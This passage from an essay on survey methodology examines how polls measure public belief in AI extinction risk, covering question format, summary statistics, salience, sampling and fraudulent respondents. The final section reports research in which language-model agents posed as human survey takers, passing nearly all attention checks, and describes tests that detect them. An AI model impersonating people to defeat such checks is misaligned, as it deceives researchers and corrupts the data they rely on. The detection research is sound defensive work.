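One likely cause is anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to numbers they have just seen. The examples in the follow-up went down to at least 1 in 10 million. The percentage question may have anchored people too, because most percentages they see in daily life are whole numbers between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is possible but extremely unlikely might write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million" on the other, and mean the same thing by both.

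The format could also affect answers even without examples. The review *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5%" risk as smaller than a "1 in 20" risk. To express the same level of danger, respondents might therefore choose a smaller probability when they write it as "1 in X". But that finding concerns how people read risks, not how they state them, and the effect would have to be enormous to explain a 600,000-fold drop.

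Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, its follow-up cannot show which of them lowered the answers. It also asked people who had already considered the subject once, and some may simply have thought again. A two-by-two experiment would separate the causes by randomly assigning new respondents to one of four versions:

| Median for extinction by AI | No examples | Examples of rare events |
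|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% in the first survey | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million in the follow-up |

Respondents answering in percentages would need to see the examples as percentages too, with the lightning risk given as 0.0003%. If their median answer were 0.002%, the examples would have lowered the answer a thousandfold with the format held constant, and the switch to "1 in X" would account for the remaining factor of 600. The group that answered "1 in X" without examples would show whether the format has the same effect when no examples are given.

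The institute has run one partial test, in which it gave respondents a new set of examples without the rarest ones. Karger told 80,000 Hours that several respondents chose the lowest number offered. This is fairly good evidence that the examples matter, though it does not measure the effect of the format. Karger thought these respondents might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they only meant that the risk was very low, their number mostly reflects the researchers' choice of examples.

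A few extreme respondents cannot explain the change in the median. For the median to be 1 in 30 million, at least half of the respondents must have given that answer or a lower one. Extreme answers can explain much of the "unlikelihood effect", in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the low probability of each path to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people with extremely low answers had driven much of that effect.

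At least half of the graduates put the probability of extinction by AI at 2% or less in the first survey, and at least half put it at 1 in 30 million or less in the second. Both results rule out a majority of the sample having a p(doom) above 10%.

### Experts and practised forecasters

Defenders of the tournament's forecasts reply that the format should affect specialists less. Many experts had settled on a p(doom) before the tournament, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than most graduates.

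There is a little indirect evidence for the first half of this argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk where Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Eight of the ten people who described themselves as experts chose the same range of probabilities before and after the talk, compared with six of the 15 who had heard little about the subject. Settled views seem to resist persuasion, but ten people is a very small sample, and a change of format is different from an attempt to persuade.

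Practised forecasters in the tournament also disagreed enormously about small probabilities. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of 163 forecasters gave a probability of exactly zero. Some of this spread must be real disagreement about AI, but the data don't show how much comes from difficulty with small numbers.

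A good forecasting record does not show that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. But 38 outcomes are too few to show whether someone can tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-a-million risk. Researchers would need many thousands of forecasts of rare events to check that directly. The tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with unprecedented events.

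Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried the rare-event examples on experts or superforecasters. By late 2025 its staff were adding tests of framing to a regular expert survey, but no published study appears to have compared the two formats among specialists. Specialists would plausibly be less affected than the public, but their figures could still change greatly. If the new format lowered the experts' median a thousandfold, far less than it lowered the public's, the median would fall from 3% to 0.003%.

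### Means, medians and thresholds

A single summary figure can also mislead, even when the question format stays the same. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults and adjusted its estimates to match the US population. The mean probability of extinction by AI was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly zero. A minority with very high answers pulled the mean well above what most people said. Rethink Priorities warned that the mean could mislead and recommended showing the whole distribution.

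The 15% median was more than seven times the 2% from the institute's graduates, although both surveys used Prolific, asked for percentages and set a deadline of 2100. The samples represented different populations, and the later poll followed a year of much heavier news coverage of AI. It also asked respondents about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which may have raised their estimates if they read it first.

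People tend to give round numbers, so answers pile up at values such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Survey researchers call this heaping. Someone whose actual estimate is around 7% will probably write 5% or 10%, and which one they write may determine whether a pollster counts them as worried.

An answer of 50% is especially ambiguous, because some people use it to mean "I have no idea". If 90 people give an average of 5% and another ten write 50% for this reason, the mean for the whole group is 9.5%, nearly double the average among those who had a view. The questionnaire for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, included instructions that defined 0%, 50% and 100%, with 50% meaning that an event is as likely as not. This should discourage some misuse, but respondents who have no idea still need another way to say so.

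A survey's result can depend heavily on how the answers are summarized. In an invented example, ten people give these probabilities of extinction by AI, in per cent: 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50, 90.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Share above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.3% | 5% | 20% |
| The person at 90% changes to 50% | 13.3% | 5% | 20% |
| Both people at 10% change to 11% | 17.5% | 5% | 40% |
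| Both people at 5% change to 10% | 18.3% | 10% | 20% |

From the original answers, one newspaper could report that the average person sees a 17% chance of extinction, and another that the typical person sees a 5% chance. In the second row, one person's change of mind lowers the mean by four points but does not change the other measures. In the third, two people change their answers by one point each, and the share above 10% doubles. Changing the wording of the threshold can have just as large an effect, since 20% of the original group are above 10% but 40% are at 10% or more, because two people chose that round number.

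The share of respondents above a threshold is the most direct of these measures for estimating prevalence, because it counts people. It is safer to publish results for several thresholds and to set them between round numbers, such as at 7% or 15%, because few people will give exactly those answers.

The gap between two groups also depends on how researchers measure it. During the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but only by about a third as a ratio, from 12 times the superforecasters' figure to about eight times. Karger told 80,000 Hours that ratios matter more for weighing costs against benefits, and percentage points matter more for a goal such as keeping the risk below 5%.

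### Choosing a way to ask

Pollsters who want to distinguish between small probabilities can use a logarithmic scale, on which each step is ten times the one before, such as 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Kestin and Soares instead used seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". That was easier for a general audience, but it would have put answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million in the same category. A logarithmic scale separates them but may anchor respondents to the range it covers. Pollsters could measure this effect by giving half the sample a scale that stops at 1 in 1,000 and the other half one that goes down to 1 in a billion.

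A logarithmic scale cannot include zero, which is a problem when 13% of adults would choose it. In the invented dataset of ten people, the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) is 6.1% if the analyst drops the person who answered zero, 4.0% if the analyst replaces that answer with 0.1%, and about 0.25% if the analyst replaces it with 1 in a quadrillion. The median is 5% with either replacement.

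Comparisons with known risks may help people who rarely deal with small numbers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger asked the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the figure of about 1 in 50,000 that Karger then gave. This example covers only one person and one question. Early results from a few hundred people in a larger experiment also suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events, though Karger did not know whether further data would confirm them.

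Researchers can check people's estimates of the risk of dying from a bee sting against death records. They have no such records for extinction, so a comparison that makes bee sting estimates more accurate might only pull extinction estimates toward the number used in the comparison. Asking people to choose between threats avoids small numbers, but it only ranks the threats.

It also helps to ask the same people twice. If many of them change their answers over a few weeks when nothing relevant has happened, their first answers were mostly guesswork. Kestin and Soares repeated their question after about an hour, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both times chose the same range. A third moved up and 7% moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the median rose from 50% to 70%, because the researchers gave each range a single value and the middle answer had moved up one range. These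 people had chosen to attend the talk, so their figures can't be generalized to the wider public. Without a comparison group that missed the talk, the study can't separate persuasion from social pressure or ordinary inconsistency.

The same survey asked people how confident they were in their answer, on a five-point scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". Before the talk, only 17% were very or completely confident. A question like this can separate people who believe the odds are even from people who chose 50% because they had no better answer. A more ambitious method is to ask for a whole distribution. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information each participant saw, so they knew the right answers. Ordinary people could be highly accurate, especially when they used a graphical tool to show how likely each possible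 value was. People have no comparable set of past observations for extinction, but a range from "1 in 1,000" to "1 in 5" would at least show that someone is very unsure.

Finally, a pollster should tell respondents what to assume about the future. Kestin and Soares told people to suppose that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who agree about the risk in each scenario could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of five because they imagine different rates of progress.

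## Checking how much the concern weighs with people

A respondent who says AI is likely to cause human extinction may have held that view for years or formed it seconds earlier, and a pollster counts both answers the same way. The difference matters for predicting what people will do. Researchers can look for it by measuring salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly a person ranks it against others, or by looking at how people behave.

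### Settled views and improvised answers

Political scientists use the term "non-attitude" for an answer with no settled opinion behind it. The idea goes back to Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers on policy changed from one interview to the next, often with no sign of a real change of mind. According to a summary by the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, the voting public tends not to hold consistent opinions across issues or over time. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, Converse found that the answers looked as if they came from two groups, one with firm opinions and one tossing a coin.

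People who answer polls at random can make a rare view look common. Suppose 27% of a sample say AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 20% of the sample switch sides when the pollster asks again. Half of the people answering at random would switch each time, so about 40% of the sample must be answering at random. Half of that group, or 20% of the sample, would say extinction is likely, which leaves only 7% who firmly believe it. The switching rate here is invented, but a pollster could find the real one by interviewing the same people twice.

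In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) gave a less bleak explanation for the same instability. They assumed that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind first. Zaller later developed this into a three-step model in which people receive messages from politicians and the media, accept some of them, and sample from the accepted ones when a pollster asks a question. Someone might remember a news story about a rogue AI agent, a chatbot that helped with a tax form and a film about killer robots, and call extinction likely or unlikely depending on which they thought of first.

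If this is right, a result of 27% doesn't necessarily mean that 27% of people believe something the others don't. At one extreme, 27% of voters always think extinction likely and the rest never do. At the other, every voter has the same mixed feelings and answers "likely" 27% of the time. A single poll would look the same in both cases, but interviewing the same voters again would distinguish them. The whole 27% would repeat their answer in the first case, but only about 7% of all voters (27% of 27%) would answer "likely" both times in the other.

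An improvised answer is still somewhat informative because it reflects ideas the person has accepted, but it is more likely to change with the news. Public First polled people for Politico within a week of widely reported warnings from AI researchers, when alarming ideas would have come to mind easily.

Both theories can be overapplied. When Zaller later reassessed his model, he defended it but thought his book had understated the force of opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and citizens may struggle to express in a survey. *Belief systems today*, a reply to Converse, argued that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. A small group with firm views about AI doom may matter more politically than a large group with passing ones.

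### Extinction and the top two issues

The Argument's poll is useful here because it asked the same voters about both extinction and their priorities. Of its 3,008 registered voters, Jain reported, 27% thought extinction by AI likely and 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of the sample did the first without doing the second. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
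|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| All other voters | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue. In the sample, 27% thought extinction likely and 6% ranked AI in their top two issues. If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of the sample (27% of 6%) would have given both, and about 2% did. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73).

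Rounding makes that conclusion less secure. The published 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the share who did both lies between 1% and 3%. Across that range, voters who thought extinction likely could have been anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to rank AI in their top two. Sampling error adds to the doubt, since 2% of the sample is only about 60 people. The Argument offers full cross-tabulations to paying subscribers, and unrounded counts would remove the rounding problem.

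Even allowing for rounding, most people who thought extinction likely did not rank AI in their top two. At most, about one in nine did. The 6% is also a poor measure of how many voters are moved by fear of extinction, because about two thirds of that group did not call extinction likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills.

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, concluded that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared the situation to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected the right to abortion. Polls before the decision showed that ending Roe was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans.

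The comparison with abortion works better for unemployment than for extinction. Voters could react to the loss of abortion rights after it happened, and they can do the same with layoffs, but not with extinction. A serious accident might make the danger feel real beforehand. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make the issue salient.

The low ranking may also be due more to the test than to how real the danger feels. The test counts only a voter's top two issues, so a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Voters may also choose issues their vote could affect, and leave out dangers that no politician seems able to change. In a July 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

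That is only indirect support, because someone can disagree with both parties and still think a better policy would work. The 48% in Politico's poll who wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI presumably thought a pause was possible. A pollster could test the two explanations by asking people who think extinction likely whether government could do anything about it. The pollster could also ask the same voters about nuclear war. If those who think nuclear war likely also leave it out of their top two, the low figure for AI reflects the ranking question more than people's views of AI.

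### Other measures of importance

Fewer people choose AI when the question is more demanding. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), written for the polling project Navigator Research, reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026. That was more than double the share in December, but far below the shares who named the cost of living or jobs.

Gallup (2026) asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The published table in *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The nearest, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% from August to October 2026 and below 0.5% from May to July. Gallup may have put some people who mentioned AI in other categories, for instance if they said it was taking jobs.

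In October, the New York Times and Siena asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| What respondents had to do | Poll | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name policy priorities | Navigator, via Boudreau, September 2026 | 16% |
| Name their two top issues | The Argument, via Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |
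| Name the country's most important problem | Gallup, August–October 2026 | 1%, for computers and technology in general |
| Name the issue that mattered most to their vote | New York Times/Siena, via Hashim and colleagues, October 2026 | Under 0.5%, including data centres |

None of these questions mentions extinction, so even the 16% includes people with quite different worries.

A closed list of issues can also mislead, because respondents can't choose an item that isn't on it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a commentary on the gap between belief and action, noted that AI was not among the 16 worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey and took its absence as a sign that people don't volunteer it as a concern. Answers to Gallup's open-ended question are much better evidence for that point.

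### The November 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections were an unusually direct test of whether concern about AI affects votes. Democrats won control of Congress after a campaign in which AI was far more prominent than before. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. By some estimates, campaigns had spent $60 million on these advertisements. Tech Oversight had found only two such advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024.

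Tech Oversight, which advocates tougher rules for the industry, argued that campaigns would not spend so much without first testing the message on voters. That is a fair argument, but the spending shows what campaign staff thought would persuade people, and the message was rarely about extinction. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned of AI's dangers. One advertisement attacked a Nebraska senator over tax breaks for Meta, and another tied an Arizona congressman to Jeff Bezos and "data center handouts".

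In surveys, voters put other issues ahead of AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published in the last week of October, reports that Gallup found the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. In the *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so chance has little effect on the national figures. But those two answers leave about 30% for all other issues combined, and that upper limit is far too high to show how many voters put AI first.

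Accounts of AI's role differ in emphasis. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) also thought that AI had not decided many votes, but that the fight over data centres was strong enough to change policy. These accounts are compatible, because an issue that moves very few votes may still tip a close race or change what candidates promise.

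Hashim also noted that campaign groups in favour of AI safety won many of their races, while Leading the Future, an industry-backed group, lost the only competitive race it entered. But in a landslide, a group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it supported. To estimate how much AI affected the vote, analysts would need to compare similar voters who did and did not hear about the issue.

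The clearest votes were on data centres themselves. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters chose to halt, suspend or ban construction in 40 of 41 local and state measures. These results are strong evidence of local opposition to data centres but weak evidence of fear of AI doom, because ballots don't record voters' reasons. Someone may vote for a ban to keep electricity bills down, to save water or to slow the development of dangerous AI. Boudreau's survey found that most Americans wanted to slow or halt construction, and it linked this to worries about energy and water.

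### What people do about it

SmarterArticles argued more broadly that inaction shows weak belief. If 53% of Americans really thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, it said, there would be boycotts, huge petitions and a bloc of single-issue voters. Instead, about 300 people joined a march in London on 28 February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

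The turnout alone can't show how many people believe in the danger, because it depends on two unknowns: the number of believers and the proportion of them who march. London has about nine million people. If every marcher was a Londoner who feared extinction, a turnout of 300 could mean that 27% of the city shared the fear and one in 8,100 of them marched, or that 1% shared it and one in 300 marched.

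Inaction is even weaker evidence about an individual. Suppose 27% of a population think extinction likely, and 1% of them join a protest, as do 0.1% of everyone else. Learning that someone stayed at home lowers the chance that they think extinction likely from 27% to 26.8%, while learning that they marched raises it to 79%. The rates are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever protest is rare even among people who think extinction likely.

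A person can also have good reasons to do nothing. Suppose a voter values their own life at $10 million and thinks a letter to a senator has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. The letter is worth half a cent to them if their p(doom) is 50%, and a twentieth of a cent if it is 5%. Both amounts are less than the price of a stamp. But if the voter values each of the world's eight billion lives as much as their own, the same letter is worth $40 million at 50% and $4 million at 5%. Whether this person writes depends much more on how they weigh other people's lives, and on whether they think letters work, than on their p(doom).

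The argument from inaction has some force against a strong reading of the polls. SmarterArticles pointed to the campaigns for same-sex marriage and against smoking in public places, which built lasting organisations. If half the population were firmly convinced that AI would destroy humanity, at least a small fraction of them would probably organise, and that would still be a large number of people. The lack of such a movement is a reason to doubt that most of the 53% hold the view with conviction, though not to think they lied to the pollster.

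Even drastic action is hard to interpret. In September 2026, according to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and stayed in the job. A count of people who leave the industry out of fear would miss Hubinger. A count of people who enter AI safety work would include some who join for the salary or because they find the research interesting.

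Pollsters who ask people what they have done need to check the answers. More people say they voted than official records show, and the same wish to look like a good citizen could lead some to claim falsely that they wrote to Congress or gave money. Few people do either about AI, so even a small share of respondents making false claims could outnumber those who did act, just as people who tend to agree with any statement can outnumber those who hold a rare belief.

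American voter files record who voted, though not for whom, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the names of people who give more than $200 to a federal candidate or political committee. Letters to Congress leave no such public record, so a pollster can only ask for details, such as which lawmaker the person wrote to and when. Records also don't show motives. A donor to a group that campaigns for AI regulation may care mostly about children's use of chatbots, so pollsters should also ask why people acted, preferably before mentioning extinction.

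### Savings and interest rates

People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save. If enough of them acted on that belief, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Some researchers have therefore looked in financial markets for signs of beliefs about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy.

The reasoning starts with a lender who wants a return of 2% a year after inflation. If there is a chance *h* each year that AI kills everyone, the lender will be around to spend the money with probability 1 − *h*, and needs an interest rate *r* such that:

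(1 − h)(1 + r) = 1.02

If a 10% chance of extinction is spread evenly over ten years, *h* is about 1.05% and *r* is about 3.1%. If every lender held that belief and acted on it, interest rates would rise by about 1.1 percentage points. If the believers held only a fifth of the money, the rise might be about 0.2 points. Government borrowing, expected growth and central bank policy can each move rates by that much, so analysts would struggle to detect the effect of the belief.

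High interest rates would not show that investors expected a disaster, either. *Transformative AI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argued that rates should rise before either a boom or a disaster. If AI were about to multiply world output, which was around $100 trillion a year, by ten or more, companies would borrow heavily to build it and profit from it. If AI were about to kill people or leave them powerless, people would rush to spend their wealth while they could. The paper suggested also looking at share prices, which should fall for companies that AI could replace and rise for those that supply it. It concluded that investors in 2023 saw little chance of transformative AI by 2043.

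Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish examined the link between AI and interest rates in a 2024 working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) cites. Their paper is more about what investors expect than what the public fears. A poll counts each adult roughly once, but a bond market weights people by the money they control, so someone with no savings has no influence on the price, however frightened they are, while the manager of a large pension fund has a great deal.

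Even investors may not trade on what they believe. An investor who expects extinction can profit from a bet on rising interest rates only if other investors come to agree before it is too late to spend the winnings. Someone who expects extinction in 60 years has little reason to sell a ten-year bond.

To find out whether fear of AI has changed how ordinary people save, a pollster would have to ask them about their pensions, debts and large purchases, and ask why they made any changes. Some people who have stopped paying into a pension may believe that AI will end the world before they retire, but many will be short of money.

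## Choosing respondents and removing false answers

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading percentage if the respondents don't represent the public, or if some make up their answers. Most of the polls discussed so far recruited respondents by random selection from a list, by telephone, or through online panels that people choose to join.

### How pollsters find people

A probability sample is drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who was in charge of methods at the center, described how Pew's panel works. Pew picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and invites people by post, so nobody can volunteer. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, and those who dislike online forms can answer by phone. This method misses people without a fixed address and the many who ignore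 the letter. Pew gives each member a base weight that reflects their chance of recruitment, then adjusts the weights for people who drop out or don't respond (Pew Research Center, 2026).

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, usually for payment. YouGov's *Global Reality Report* (2026) describes recruiting members through search engines, social media and affiliates, then recruiting more from groups with too few members. Such a panel leaves out anyone who is rarely online or has no interest in surveys. Child Trends' *Online surveys* summarised an older Pew test in which every online sample had too many politically and civically active people and too many adults without children. Politically active people are more likely to have read about AI doom, so an opt-in poll could overstate how many people have heard of it.

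Telephone pollsters such as Quinnipiac dial numbers at random, which lets them reach people who never go online. But most people don't answer calls from strangers, and response rates are usually below 10%. Some people are also less candid with an interviewer than when answering on a screen. Quinnipiac probably used telephone interviews for its September poll and Politico's was online, so the method may explain part of the ten-point gap between the two polls.

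Weighting can correct only some of these gaps. Pew's 2024 study weighted an opt-in sample by age, gender, education, race, region and whether people lived in a metropolitan area. That would not correct a shortage of parents, or of people bored by politics, except where those groups also differ in the weighted characteristics.

Kennedy said that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results when they measure the opinion of all adults on a topic. Opt-in polls have given wrong results for young adults, and for rare behaviours and beliefs such as support for political violence. Such errors are therefore less likely to affect a figure like Yahoo/YouGov's 53% than an estimate of how many people have joined a protest about AI. Kennedy added that poor weighting had made some probability polls very inaccurate in recent elections.

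### What weighting costs in precision

Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise. The design effect expresses this loss as an increase in variance, and the margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so:

adjusted margin = simple margin × √(design effect)

For 1,300 respondents, the simple margin of error is 2.7 points. A design effect of 1.7 raises it to 3.5 points (2.7 × √1.7), which makes the poll as precise as a simple random sample of about 765 people (1,300 divided by 1.7).

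When only weighting contributes to the design effect, a standard approximation is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the earlier example of graduates and non-graduates, half the sample had a weight of 0.76 and half a weight of 1.24. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.06, so the design effect is 1.06. A design effect of 1.7 would require much more unequal weights, such as 0.16 for half the respondents and 1.84 for the other half.

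Published margins show that values around 1.7 are common. UMass Lowell's *National Survey of American Adults* (2026) used YouGov's panel, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed adults that summer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published margins.

| Poll | Respondents | Simple margin | Published margin | Implied design effect | Equivalent random sample |
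|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Lowell/YouGov, March 2026 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.05 points | 1.7 | about 590 |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 1,036 | 3.0 points | 4.1 points | 1.8 | about 570 |
| Quinnipiac, May 2026 | 1,316 | 2.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.6 | about 830 |

A sample can have a low design effect and still be biased. If a pollster surveyed only subscribers to an AI safety newsletter, and their ages and education happened to match the census, every weight would be 1, and so would the design effect.

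### Careless and dishonest answers

People who take surveys for money earn more by answering quickly than by answering carefully. Mercer (2026), in the Pew study *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, calls those who make no effort to answer truthfully "bogus respondents". The study surveyed 11,114 US adults from an opt-in source in November 2024 and included four trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Of those surveyed, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist; 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920; 10% said they had visited the International Space Station; and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

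If 10% of a sample will claim to have been in space, a similar share might falsely claim to have marched against AI. Researchers can correct for false answers if they know how common such answers are, but it is better to remove the respondents who give them.

Mercer compared three ways of removing false answers. The first dropped everyone who failed a trap question. The second used an automated system from the survey company CloudResearch, which checks people's devices and asks them a few questions before the survey starts. The third kept only respondents whose name and address matched a record in a national voter file.

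| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated screening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an unusable answer to an open question | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Voter-file matching made the sample worse because it mostly removed honest people who didn't want to give their name and address. Among those who declined, only 3% had said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The traps did about as well as the automated system while removing far fewer people. Neither solved the problem, and after both, respondents still favoured whichever answer appeared near the top. A poll that always lists "very concerned" first could therefore exaggerate concern. AP-NORC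 guards against this by reversing the order of the options for half its sample.

Bogus answers bias survey results because the people who give them tend to say yes and to make the same false claims about themselves. Many claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look for people in those groups. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, as did 15% of those who gave their age as under 30. On probability panels, between 1% and 2% of all respondents did so.

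This casts some doubt on YouGov's 2023 finding that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect humanity to end within a decade. Suppose that 20% of genuine respondents of every age expect this, and that bogus respondents, who always say "likely", make up 15% of the apparent under-30s and 3% of the apparent over-65s. The poll would show 32% of the young and 22% of the old expecting it, a ten-point gap where none exists. These proportions are invented, and YouGov screens its members, so the true distortion may be much smaller. A probability sample would test the age gap better.

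In December 2023, a YouGov poll for The Economist appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) called the result almost certainly wrong. When Pew asked its probability panel about the Holocaust, very few young people denied it, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked*.

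The other poll, for the Bible Society, put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12% in 2024, up from 8% in 2018. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that the society withdrew its report after YouGov re-examined the data with newer tools and found fraud. Lamb, reporting for CNN, gave the samples as 19,101 and 13,146 people. The simple margin of error on the 12% was about half a point, so chance could not have produced the rise, and the large samples probably made people trust it more. The British Social Attitudes survey, run by the research organisation NatCen, found that monthly attendance among Christians under 35 was well below its pre-pandemic level.

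### Language models that take surveys

Pollsters also have to guard against AI agents posing as people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that completed surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and set of opinions. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. It always answered no when asked whether it had done something impossible, such as visiting the moon.

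Survey designers wrote attention checks to catch people who skim. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that a language model reads every word and can follow complicated instructions, so these checks no longer separate honest respondents from fraudulent ones. Mercer notes that many of them already missed most bogus respondents and confused some genuine ones.

AI agents that can pass as people might still be rare in practice. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Several tests were useless because agents passed them or too many people failed. The five best relied on behavior that distinguishes agents from people, such as typing at an unnaturally even speed or following instructions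 hidden from human readers. Only 2.4% of the people observed in person failed any of the five. The researchers then ran the same survey on seven online platforms.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People watched in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
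| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

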